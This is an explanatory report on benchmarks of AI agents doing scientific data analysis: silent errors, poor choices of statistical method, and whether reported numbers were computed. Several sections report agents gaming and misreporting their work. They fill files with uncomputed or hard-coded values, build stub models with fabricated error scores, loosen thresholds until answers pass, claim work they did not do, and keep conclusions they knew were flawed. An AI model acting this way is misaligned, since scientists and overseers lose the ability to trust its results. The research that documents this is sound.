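| Correctness of the code | 30% | 43% | 36% |
| Accuracy of the data | 60% | 21% | 16% |
| Completeness of the files | 5% | 92% | 90% |
| Overall | | 34% | 28.5% |

Four other models in the OpenCode harness scored between 18% and 21% overall. Codex's 34% is an average score, not the share of papers it reproduced. Qiu and colleagues counted a full reproduction only if a run scored above 90% on all four criteria, and no agent achieved this on any task. The limits on memory and running time may have caused some failures, since agents often chose methods that exceeded them. In several tasks, agents also filled output files with numbers they had not computed.

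Many of the errors came from small or reasonable-looking changes to the physics. In a nuclear physics task, the paper's method recalculates the forces on each particle as the particles rearrange, but the agent used fixed forces. It got the total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei about right, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. Someone who checked only the binding energies would probably have accepted the simulation.

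In another task, the agent confused two similar symbols, k and κ. An older paper on quarks used k for the strength of the force that binds them, but the agent wrote its program in a more modern notation, in which κ sets the mass of the quarks.

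## How can an analysis run without error and still be wrong?

A *silent error* produces a plausible but wrong result without an error message. The nuclear physics simulation with fixed forces contained one, yet it finished and its binding energies looked right. Python stops when it cannot execute an instruction, but not when the instruction is wrong for the data. In recent tests, agents seldom fail because their code crashes. More often they choose the wrong rows, cut-off or measure, and the code processes that choice correctly.

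Suppose the biologist with the twelve mice downloads a second table of gene activity, whose values are already base-2 logarithms. One gene has a value of 8 in the untreated mice and 10 in the treated ones. Each step of 1 on this scale is a doubling, so the true activities are 2⁸ = 256 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, a fourfold difference. An agent that assumes the table holds raw counts takes the logarithm again and gets log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. It converts the difference back, 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25, and reports that the gene is 1.25 times as active in the treated mice.

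The code runs without error because 8 and 10 are valid inputs for a logarithm. The p-value may still be small, since the treated mice still have the higher values. But if the biologist keeps only genes that change at least twofold, she will discard this one. Some software can catch the mistake. DESeq2, for example, accepts only whole numbers, so it would reject most tables of logarithms with an error message.

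### Where silent errors enter

Silent errors are common even when an agent checks its own work. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its plan, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks. In 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. The true number of silent errors is probably higher, because this count leaves out runs that earned partial credit.

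An analysis can be wrong because its input files don't match. Genome databases release new versions in which many genes have different positions. If an agent aligns reads to one version and takes gene positions from another, it counts reads from the wrong stretches of DNA but still produces a full table. In one *OmicsBench* task, some attempts used gene coordinates from the wrong version of the genome.

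Errors of *unit or scale* include taking a logarithm twice and confusing dollars with cents in re-implemented economics papers. A wrong *filter* keeps or removes the wrong rows. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that defines a group of patients by the dates of their visits instead of their diagnoses. A study of people diagnosed in 2025 would then include anyone who had a check-up that year, even if they were diagnosed a decade earlier. An agent's explanation can also contradict its code, so a user who reads only the explanation will miss the error. For instance, the agent may say it excluded trial accounts when its query includes them.

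A *join* combines two tables by matching their rows. One agent described by Yan and colleagues had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It gave no rule for pairing the rows, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. Another agent used a join that keeps only rows with a match in both tables, which dropped a whole year of data. An average over the remaining years could look normal.

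Finally, an agent may replace the method the user specified without being asked, such as picking genes based on keywords in their names instead of running a statistical test. This *change of method* differs from choosing a poor statistical method when the user has left the choice open.

Software can catch some of these errors more easily than others. Yan and colleagues built a harness called RADAR that compares each step with what the data contain and, for example, rejects a join that has no pairing rule. Among delivered results, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, while errors in selecting the data or the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A simple check can detect that joining two five-row tables would produce 25 rows, but detecting that an analysis covers the wrong patients requires knowing which patients the question is about.

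*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested language models on preparing data from a long-running survey. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed the errors. A scientist with new data has no correct dataset to compare against. However, not every difference from the correct dataset matters. The best model used different labels for ethnic groups, but its data gave the same coefficients as the correct dataset in all six regressions the researchers tried.

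### A study posed one step at a time

Most bioinformatics benchmarks pose a whole analysis in one request. *OmicsBench* divides each analysis into subtasks and poses them one by one in a single session, as a scientist might. It has 97 tasks with 662 subtasks, typically seven per task. The tasks come from published studies, whose results serve as the answer key.

One task uses data on human kidney cells, some of which are in a rare state marked by the gene VCAM1. The agent first lists the 15 genes whose activity rises most in the cells in this state and the 15 whose activity falls most. In later subtasks, it builds on its earlier answers to determine which gene-controlling proteins become more or less active, and whether the DNA around certain genes becomes easier to reach.

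The researchers tested 12 models, two of them also in a second harness, and ran every task three times with feedback and three times without. Without feedback, the agent moves on to the next subtask whatever its score. With feedback, an agent that scores below 0.7 out of 1 learns that its answer fell short, but not why, and gets up to three attempts.

Mean scores ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5 without feedback, and from 0.54 to 0.67 with it. These averages include partial credit, so 0.57 does not mean that 57% of the answers were right. Excluding multiple-choice questions, only 15% to 24% of subtasks scored at least 0.7 on the first attempt, and 22% to 34% did so within three attempts.

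Every agent's score fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first subtask and the second, and later scores almost always stayed below the first. Agents also scored lower on subtasks that depended on earlier answers than on those that did not. Silent errors would produce this pattern if they spread, since a gene wrongly left off the first list is also missing from any analysis of that list. But later subtasks involve different questions, which may be harder, so the scores do not show how much of the drop comes from inherited errors.

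Feedback raised scores by 0.09 to 0.13, but some of this gain may not reflect better analysis. An agent can loosen a threshold until its gene list passes, and on multiple-choice questions agents tended to guess until they ran out of options. The benchmark also keeps the best attempt, so scores would rise somewhat even if an agent varied its answers at random. The researchers call the gains an upper bound on how much feedback helps.

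### How the answers went wrong

To find out why agents failed, the researchers had an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, examine every attempt at 150 of the subtasks that was made without feedback and scored below 0.7. The judge first chose from 13 labels, ten of them from BixBench3. For every agent, the most common problem was returning far too many or far too few results, which accounted for 25% to 71% of the labels, depending on the agent.

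The judge also described each failure in general terms, without naming genes or diseases. A program grouped similar descriptions into 12 kinds of failure, which the researchers sorted into five families.

| Family | Share of an agent's grouped failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too many results | 37–55% | The agent returns the same number of top genes for every group of cells, when the task asks for the few that set each group apart |
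| The agent's own criterion | 22–34% | It tests only a list of candidate genes that it wrote itself |
| A different procedure | 10–16% | It uses p-values without correcting for the number of tests |
| Prior knowledge in place of data | 3–15% | It adds well-known genes that the data do not support |
| Too few results | 4–12% | It filters two datasets so strictly that they have almost nothing in common |

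The shares leave out Grok 4.3, which wrote the answer from memory in half of its grouped failures.

An agent that applies its own criterion may be following common practice. For example, many biologists require both a small p-value and a minimum change in gene activity. But if the task specifies only the p-value, the extra condition removes genes that belong in the answer. Some of the other failures may be disagreements with the answer key more than errors. A request for the few genes that distinguish a group doesn't specify how many, but the answer key contains the number that the original study reported.

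Muralidharan and colleagues found similar behaviour when they reviewed 25 of their epigenomics problems by hand. Agents used the wrong unit, threshold, statistic or layer of the data. On four problems, GPT-5.5's code produced the correct answer, but the model replaced it with the result of a more familiar workflow or with an answer based on biological expectations.

The five families cover only 42% of the failed attempts in *OmicsBench*, and most of the rest were one-off mistakes. The judge's labels are also uncertain. When it labelled the same 100 failures twice, its choices mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But it could have made the same mistakes both times, and the researchers did not compare its labels with those of human experts. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the models tested, although the researchers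 removed model names from the records it read.

### Corrupted and misleading inputs

In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa and colleagues tested what agents do when given bad data. The benchmark has ten pipelines, including one that searches for the mutation behind cystic fibrosis in a family and one that identifies viruses in a sample from a sick dolphin. On intact inputs, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%.

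Completed runs of the same task can still give different results. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks and compared the lists it produced by their *Jaccard index*, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The index was 1 for the cystic fibrosis mutation but 0 for mutations in evolving *E. coli* bacteria. The average over the nine tasks is 0.48, but the paper gives 0.43, apparently because it counts the missing tenth task as zero.

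The researchers then damaged the input files and read the agent's logs to see whether it noticed.

| What the researchers did to the files | Tasks | Tasks where the agent flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced about 90% of the letters in the reads with N, for "unknown", and set all quality scores to zero | 6 | 6 |
| Changed every entry in a single-cell count table to 777 | 1 | 1 |
| Filled a table of gene differences with constant, uninformative values | 1 | 0 |
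| Inserted 1,600 extra letters at random places in genome files | 1 | 0 |
| Scrambled the information about the samples | 1 | 0 |

The agent flagged the crudest damage but missed damage that left files looking more normal. In the cystic fibrosis task, where the sample information was wrong, it finished the analysis and reported an incorrect result. Fa and colleagues argue that a human analyst would usually spot implausible values or scrambled information. An analyst would likely notice a table of constant values, but would be less likely to notice extra letters scattered through bacterial genomes millions of letters long.

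Even when the agent flagged the damage, it often carried on. In three tasks it looked for a way around the problem, typically by trying another analysis or downloading reference data. In a fourth it continued until a program failed. It correctly stopped in the single-cell task, where the table was full of 777s.

In another test, the researchers added a misleading file to each task, and the agent wrongly used it in two of the ten tasks. In one, its code collected every file with a certain ending and so included the genome of an unrelated bacterium. In the other, the agent searched for bacteria using a database of viruses. A user could miss either of these input errors in a finished results table.

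Long prompts caused failures that were easier to see. When the researchers put between 808 and 1,877 words of related but unnecessary background before the instructions, completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points. It fell by 100 points in three tasks, where the agent kept restating the instructions and then stopped, but rose by 75 points in the *E. coli* task. Each condition had only one run per task, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle bad inputs better.

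### Beyond biology

Agents fail in similar ways in other fields, though the evidence is less direct. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research problems from seven scientific domains. Each agent took every problem from the first idea to a written report. A judge agent then searched the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure, using the code, data and logs as well as the report.

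The judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run. Engineering faults, such as crashes and numerical overflows, made up 7.9% of these failures, although they account for seven of the 45 kinds, or about 16%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures, 1,396 over its 100 runs, compared with 1,818 for the agent with the most.

In the closest parallel to *OmicsBench*, the agent replaced the measure the task required with one that was easier to achieve in 68.1% of runs. In 72.1% of runs, the code did not match the method described in the report. A high score can hide such a change. One task asked an agent to learn from example solutions how to solve a family of equations. For one equation, the accompanying notes gave the exact solution, sin(πx), and the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. Its error was close to zero, but the agent had not learned from the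 examples as the task required.

Another agent reported that a simple model outperformed a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. The arithmetic was correct, but the network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and the agent noted that values above 0.6 were typical. In its self-review, the agent called the main finding uninterpretable, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

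According to the judge, agents identified a critical flaw and then reported the unrevised conclusion in 82.5% of runs, much like the agent that flagged damaged files and carried on. The figure is less certain than it looks, because Fei and colleagues treat the group of failures it belongs to as lower-confidence. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (kappa of 0.75 across all 45 kinds of failure), but the researchers do not report agreement for each kind. An audit this detailed would probably also find faults in many studies by human scientists.

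The typical error also depends on the field. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), errors in biology were concentrated in the choice or use of a method (29.8%), often because a model identified the right entities but applied a generic method to them. Physics had the highest rate of errors in the variables (14.5%), in which a model found the right equation but matched it to the wrong quantities or units. Some of the stronger models still mostly misapplied methods. Others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made this error less often but misdescribed the relationships between variables more often.

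## Do agents choose the right statistical method?

Agents do not reliably choose the right statistical method. Chat tools mostly gave the same results as Stata and SPSS when the prompt named the test, but agents do much worse when they have to work out the method themselves. On GeneBench-Pro, a set of simulated biology problems that specify what to estimate but not how, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1% in September 2026. In many failures, the agent notices the warning sign in the data but still uses an unsuitable method.

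### What the choice involves

An analyst starts by defining the estimand, the quantity she wants to estimate, because different methods can estimate different quantities from the same table. She then needs to know how the data were produced, including which measurements came from the same person and why some values are missing. Every method depends on assumptions, some of which she can check with plots or further calculations. If a check fails, she has to change the plan rather than just clean the data and continue.

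Take an invented single-cell study with six donors, three of them ill, and 1,000 cells from each. The table has 6,000 rows, and a t-test that compares the ill donors' cells with the healthy donors' cells will accept all of them. But the test assumes that the rows are independent, and cells from one donor resemble one another because they share the same genes and went through the lab together. Suppose the correlation between cells from the same donor is ρ = 0.05, which means that differences between donors account for 5% of the variation. With m cells per donor, the *design effect* is

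1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95.

The 6,000 cells therefore carry about as much information as 6,000 / 50.95 ≈ 118 independent ones. The t-test understates the standard error by a factor of √50.95, or about seven. A difference that looks like five standard errors is really about 0.7 of one, which could easily be chance. For a gene that the illness does not affect, the test would give p < 0.05 about 78% of the time instead of 5%. The usual correction for testing many genes would not fix this, because it works only if each p-value is valid.

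Sequencing 2,000 cells per donor instead of 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 118 to 119. With six donors, it can never exceed 6 / 0.05 = 120, however many cells each donor provides. Sequencing 1,000 cells from each of twelve donors would double it from 118. The analyst can get a valid test by adding up each gene's counts within each donor and comparing the three ill donors with the three healthy ones, or by fitting a model with a term for the donor. An agent could easily miss the problem, since the only clue may be a column of donor names.

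### Choosing a test

Early benchmarks mostly tested statistical knowledge. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes StatQA as a multiple-choice test in which a model picks a suitable procedure but does not run it. *StatEval* (2025) also consists of text-only problems. A model could do well on both and still overlook a donor column in a real data file.

Miao and colleagues built P-Bench to test whether agents can both choose a statistical method and carry out the analysis. Its 425 tasks come from economics papers, cancer studies and biostatistics teaching materials. Given a question, a dataset and a description of the data, the agent has to choose a test, run it in R, and report a p-value and whether to reject the *null hypothesis*, usually the assumption that there is no effect. The researchers compare both results with those of a reference analysis. The tasks cover 17 categories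 of method, and none accounts for more than 19% of tasks, so an agent cannot succeed by always using the same one. Some datasets contain traps such as outliers or clustered observations, like the cells in the donor example.

In one task, the agent had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour was associated with its *purity*, the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few tumours had extreme values. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still fitted a linear regression, and got a highly significant association. The reference method was a Spearman test, which replaces each value with its rank, so it makes no difference how far the highest value is above the rest. This test showed no significant association.

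Switching to ranks also changes the question slightly. A regression slope estimates how much purity changes per extra mutation, whereas the Spearman test assesses whether purity tends to rise or fall as mutations increase. If the extreme tumours are real and the analyst needs the slope, they might keep the regression and report how much it depends on those tumours. But GPT-5.4 reported an association produced by a few tumours, which would mislead a reader under either approach.

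Miao and colleagues also trained a model, Fisher-R1, to choose better. It first learned from 3,851 example analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which inspected the data and checked assumptions before settling on a method. It then practised on simulated tasks and received a reward that depended mostly on its p-value. The reward converts each p-value to a number of standard errors, z, and shrinks as the agent's z moves away from the correct one:

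reward = exp(−|z(agent) − z(reference)|).

If the reference p-value is 0.05 (z = 1.96) and the agent reports 0.01 (z = 2.58), this part of the reward is exp(−0.62) ≈ 0.54. An agent therefore gets some credit for a p-value that is close, but can't get full credit by merely guessing that the result is significant.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 outperformed GPT-5.4 and solved about 60 tasks for every 50 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved, a relative gain of 21%. This suggests that some poor choices of method come from a lack of practice, which training can correct. The same team designed the training tasks and the benchmark, and both contain some of the same kinds of trap, so the gain may be smaller on data from other sources.

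Two other benchmarks also have agents carry out statistical analyses. *StatABench* (2026) uses an LLM judge to grade open-ended modelling reports. *DARE* (2026) introduces RStatBench, a set of 100 tasks in R. The correct outputs came from running existing scripts, and a language model then wrote questions to match them. Because each question starts from a method already chosen, RStatBench is a better test of finding and using R functions than of choosing a method that suits the data.

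### GeneBench-Pro

The most demanding test of these decisions comes from OpenAI. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, April 2026) introduced 103 problems in genetics and related fields. A harder version, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, June 2026), has 129 problems on subjects such as cancer, ancient DNA and forensic genetics. The agent gets data files, a short description and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate, and has to find the method itself. All the data are simulated, which lets the designers ensure that each problem has only one right answer.

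Li and Ho measure the length of a problem by its number of *decision points*. A decision point is a step where a plausible wrong choice would change the later analysis and a careful analyst could work out the right choice from the files. Opening a file or adjusting a minor setting does not count. Problems have between 3 and 13 decision points (median six). An attempt passes only if every requested answer is correct or within a set tolerance, so small error rates compound. An agent that made each of six independent decisions correctly 90% of the time would pass only 53% of its attempts.

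| Model | GeneBench, April 2026 | GeneBench-Pro, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | – | 31.5% |

The scores are average pass rates over repeated attempts, usually ten per problem but five for the Pro models and Claude Opus 4.8. They depend heavily on how much reasoning the model does before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% with reasoning switched off, 22.5% at the medium setting and 28.7% at the maximum.

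The failures also cluster on particular problems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts on 45.7% of the problems and passed at least half of its attempts on another 30.2%. If it had a 28.7% chance of passing on every attempt at every problem, it would fail all ten attempts on only about 3% of them. Running the agent again would therefore rarely solve a problem it had failed.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 37.1% for that model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than in June, but a footnote refers to version 13 of the benchmark, so some problems may have changed. The newer model's gain is therefore about five percentage points, although a comparison with the June paper would suggest eight. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, so 37.1%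 may understate what agents can now do. In June, OpenAI predicted that agents might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but the September score was still far from that.

OpenAI built this benchmark and tested its own models on it, so the ranking of companies needs independent confirmation. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark was biased against GPT models, because it had used them to find weaknesses in the problems and make them harder. It argues that the results don't show this bias, since competitors' models at best matched the GPT model of their time. But most of the problems are private, so outsiders cannot check whether something else about them favours GPT models. The September comparison also has no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which refuse most of the questions. OpenAI gave 50 problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for outside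 testing.

Some of the failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. Eleven outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found several mistakes in earlier drafts. In one problem, the designers had implemented a standard method for genetic correlation incorrectly, so an agent that used the method correctly could have failed. In another, the grading rejected a defensible way of handling uncertain ancestry. Li and Ho corrected these mistakes, but the other 47 problems had no outside review.

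The reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, although the paper gives 10 to 40. An agent's attempt costs several dollars, so a scientist can afford many attempts but still needs a way to tell which are right.

### The DRX1 problem

One GeneBench-Pro problem concerns *carrier screening*. A carrier has one faulty copy of a gene and is usually healthy, but if both parents are carriers, each child has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two faulty copies and having the disease. In this simulated case, a woman of African ancestry has had a negative carrier test for the gene DRX1. The agent must estimate the chance that she is a carrier anyway, and then the risk of an affected conceptus if her partner comes from a given list of people.

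The agent receives five tables, which list the screened adults, the potential partners, control samples of known status, the DNA variants the test looks for, and the raw measurements. The correct analysis has three stages, and each has a tempting shortcut.

The first stage is to decide who carries a faulty copy of DRX1. The shortcut of counting every positive row in the measurements as a carrier can overcount them. Some positive rows come from similar stretches of DNA elsewhere in the genome that look like a deletion in DRX1. Others are markers inherited together on one copy of the chromosome, so two positive rows may represent one faulty copy.

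Next, the agent has to estimate from the controls how often the test misses a carrier. The shortcut is to pool all the controls, but the test is worse at finding one type of deletion in people of African ancestry. If π is the share of people who are carriers, s the share of carriers whom the test detects, and f the share of non-carriers who wrongly test positive, the risk that remains after a negative test is

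π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people are carriers, there are no false positives, and the test detects 60% of carriers of African ancestry and 95% of carriers of European ancestry. A person of African ancestry who tests negative then has a 0.04 / 0.94, or 4.3%, chance of being a carrier. If the controls contain equal numbers from each group, pooling them gives a detection rate of 77.5% and an estimated risk of 2.4%.

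In the last stage, the agent combines this risk with the share of carriers among potential partners. Only some partners have test results, and the shortcut is to average over those. If 80% of the tested partners came from a group with 10% carriers and 20% from a group with 40%, the average would be 16%, but the correct figure would be 25% if the full list were split evenly between the two groups. Because the couple's risk is a product, the errors from the two shortcuts multiply. In the invented example, taking both would put the risk at 37% of its true value.

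The correct answers to the benchmark's problem are a remaining risk of 0.0396 and a couple's risk of 0.00277. These values imply that about 28% of the listed partners are carriers, since 0.0396 × 0.28 × 1/4 ≈ 0.00277. An agent that averaged over only the tested partners would also report a small, plausible probability, so the size of its answer would not reveal the error.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

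Li and Ho read the summaries that the models wrote of their own work. They found that in many failed attempts, the model had noticed the relevant clue but treated it as a local problem in the data and left the rest of its plan unchanged. Li and Ho call this a gap between noticing and acting, and conclude that newer models are better mainly because they act on what they notice.

In one example, the models had to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six *peptides*, or fragments of the protein. GPT-5.5 found four faulty calibration runs, removed them, corrected the measurements and averaged all six peptides. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar corrections but also estimated the variant's effect separately for each peptide. Two peptides gave different results from the others because the variant interfered with their measurement, so the model left them out.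 Both models recognised that the measurements contained artifacts, but only GPT-5.6 Sol excluded peptides from its final estimate because of them.

Their main statistical example concerns patients who start a drug at different times. The agent has to estimate how the drug affects the time until some event, such as a relapse. GPT-5.5 used a *Cox model*, the standard method for such data. It describes a patient's risk at time t as

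h(t) = h₀(t) exp(βA(t) + γX),

where h₀(t) is the baseline risk, A(t) is 1 while the patient is on the drug and 0 otherwise, and X stands for characteristics such as age. GPT-5.5 correctly allowed for the drug taking 90 days to work, and included age, sex, genotype and how ill each patient was at the start.

But the data contained a biomarker that changed over time. Doctors used it to decide whom to treat, and the drug then altered it. An ordinary Cox model can't handle this *treatment-confounder feedback*. Leaving the biomarker out may make the drug look harmful, because the sickest patients get the drug, while including the biomarker removes any benefit the drug achieves by improving it.

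GPT-5.6 Sol used a *marginal structural model*, which deals with the feedback by giving patients different weights. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 patients with a high biomarker and 20 of 100 with a low one. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the treatment the patient received. In the high group, the 80 treated patients each get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and the 20 untreated ones each get 1 / 0.2 = 5. The weights of the treated and untreated patients then each add up to 100, as they also do in the low group. In the weighted data, treatment no longer depends on the biomarker, so the analyst can compare treated and untreated patients without including the biomarker in the Cox model. GPT-5.6 Sol used a version that keeps the weights from becoming too large. It also excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug when the study began.

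The weights work only if the data include every important factor that affects both treatment and outcome. The designers of a simulated problem can make sure of that, but a scientist with hospital records usually can't, so the more advanced model is not necessarily the safer choice.

This example is weaker evidence for the gap than the peptides are. The published excerpt from GPT-5.5 mentions the timing of treatment but not the changing biomarker, so the model may not have recognised the feedback. More generally, Li and Ho chose the examples by hand and relied on the models' own short accounts, so they can't say what share of failures fit the pattern. One outside reviewer thought most agents failed on discrepancies in the data because they were not cautious enough about them, which could mean they missed some altogether.

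The pattern does occur elsewhere, as with GPT-5.4 and the tumour outliers, or the agent in *BioAgent Bench* that carried on with damaged files. An agent may therefore mention outliers or missing data in its report without having accounted for them in its analysis.

### Questions about cause

An analyst who wants to know whether one thing causes another has to choose a method, and the data alone can't settle which one is right. Suppose employment falls from 100 to 97 in a state that raises its minimum wage and from 100 to 95 in a neighbouring state that doesn't. A before-and-after comparison gives an estimate that the policy eliminated 3 jobs per 100. A *difference-in-differences* analysis subtracts the neighbour's change and gives an estimate that the policy saved 2. The second estimate is right only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both states without the policy, which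 can't be checked from these four numbers.

Choosing such a design and justifying its assumptions is called *identification*, and calculating the effect is *estimation*. An agent can choose the right design but make a coding mistake, or correctly calculate the wrong comparison. According to *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), many earlier benchmarks cannot separate the two. One of these, QRData, includes some problems about estimating effects but does not grade identification separately. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* grades both, so its results can show which one went wrong. *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

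Some agents have a component that picks the method. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes Causal-Copilot, which selects from a library that includes matching and instrumental variables. *Matching* compares treated people with similar untreated ones, and works if the data record every important difference between them. An *instrumental variable* is something that affects whether people get the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Distance to a clinic might qualify, unless people who live near clinics are also richer. An agent can't verify either condition from the column names, so it needs outside knowledge or an answer from the scientist.

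*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tests an agent on 231 simulated datasets with known effects. In its most direct evaluation, the researchers fixed the analysis plan and varied the capabilities they gave the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This evaluation shows how well the agent carries out a plan, but not whether it would choose a good one.

The researchers also used data from a well-known American experiment, which found that job training raised average earnings in 1978 by $1,794. To make sure the model was not recalling this figure from its training data, they resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the trained group's earnings by up to twice the original effect in either direction. With the largest upward shift, for example, the correct answer becomes $1,794 + 2 × $1,794 = $5,382.

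## Were the reported numbers actually computed?

Agents compute most of the numbers they report, but they attribute some to the wrong experiment and never compute others. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), human annotators examined 211 results in papers written by agents and traced 158 of them to a matching entry in the agents' files. Another 47 appeared in the files only as a different result, such as another model's error. The annotators found no source for the remaining six.

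### Four problems that people call fabrication

Suppose the biologist with the twelve mice asks an agent to train a model that predicts from gene activity which mice received the drug. She wants the model's average accuracy over 50 random splits of the mice into a training group and a test group. The agent's report could be false in four ways.

| Problem | What the agent does | What its files contain |
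|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The code crashes, and the agent reports 83% anyway | No run that gave 83% |
| Placeholder | It enters 50% to test the plotting code and never replaces it | The 50%, but no run that gave it |
| False claim of completed work | It runs 5 splits and reports an average over 50 | Five real results |
| Misattributed number | It reports 97%, the accuracy on the training mice | The 97%, labelled as training accuracy |

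Each problem needs a different check. Searching the files for the reported number might expose the invented 83%, but it would miss the misattributed 97%, which does appear in them. Recomputing the average of the five results might not reveal the false claim about the splits, because the average could be correct. A forgotten placeholder and a deliberate invention can look identical in the final file, and only the record of the run can show which one occurred.

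A reported value can be correct without coming from the data. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes agents for Earth science, gives the example of an answer that put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly correct, but it was not in the data the agent had received, so it must have come from the model's training. During early development, agents also published made-up climate averages and lookup tables and cited real datasets as their source.

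### From a failed simulation to a finished file

PRBench, the test in which agents reproduce physics papers without the authors' code, shows how invented values can enter scientific results. Qiu and colleagues saw the same sequence in several tasks. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code crashes, runs too slowly or fails to converge. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fills the required files using a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or values typed directly into the program (*hard-coded* values). These files pass a check that looks only at their format.

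One of these tasks involved the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for simulating chains of interacting quantum particles. It builds an approximate description of the chain, then sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve the approximation. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but its sweeping stage only repeated the initial build-up. The scripts that made the figures then drew exponential curves with hard-coded decay rates instead of plotting the simulation's results. The values in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

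When agents grade their own work, a failure like this can come with a good score. In *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026), agents build models for eight problems about gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that colliding black holes send out, and record the models' accuracy. For four of the eight problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced *stub* models, which look like models but do no real modelling, and hard-coded their error scores. Hy3 Preview Free also produced placeholder outputs instead of working models. Islam and colleagues therefore ignored the agents' own scores and recalculated them with a program that the agents could read but not change.

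Other unreliable scores in gwBenchmarks came from real calculations. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini tested their waveform models on only 20 and 64 examples, respectively, instead of the full validation set. Several agents used a simpler measure of error than the one the task required. The models these agents built did work, so the researchers could still grade them properly.

Agents carrying out whole research projects also invented values. Fei and colleagues found that they reported numbers for runs that had never happened and made up sources and citations. These inventions are hard to refute from the agent's files because there is no record that could contradict them.

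A hard-coded value is not always made up. In one run from the same study, the agent had to search for the version of a quantum error-correcting code that made the fewest errors. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only if the user turned it on. The agent had probably found the answer with that search in an earlier session. But anyone who ran the program with its default settings would get the stored answer back without testing it.

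Hard-coding was fairly uncommon when agents re-implemented social science papers. Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini inspect the code from 335 runs, and it classed 293 as clean. The other 42 received slightly lower grades on average, so hard-coding did not seem to raise the agents' grades.

### Claims that do not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues, tests whether agents report their own research honestly. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine agents each received the papers, code, data and proposed directions, ran experiments, and wrote up the results as new papers. They had no time limit. The instructions listed all the conditions, including that every number in an agent's paper had to match an entry in its logs.

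A grading agent running GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none of those 21 also met the requirements for completeness and scientific quality.

| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers with false claims of completed work |
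|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 9 |
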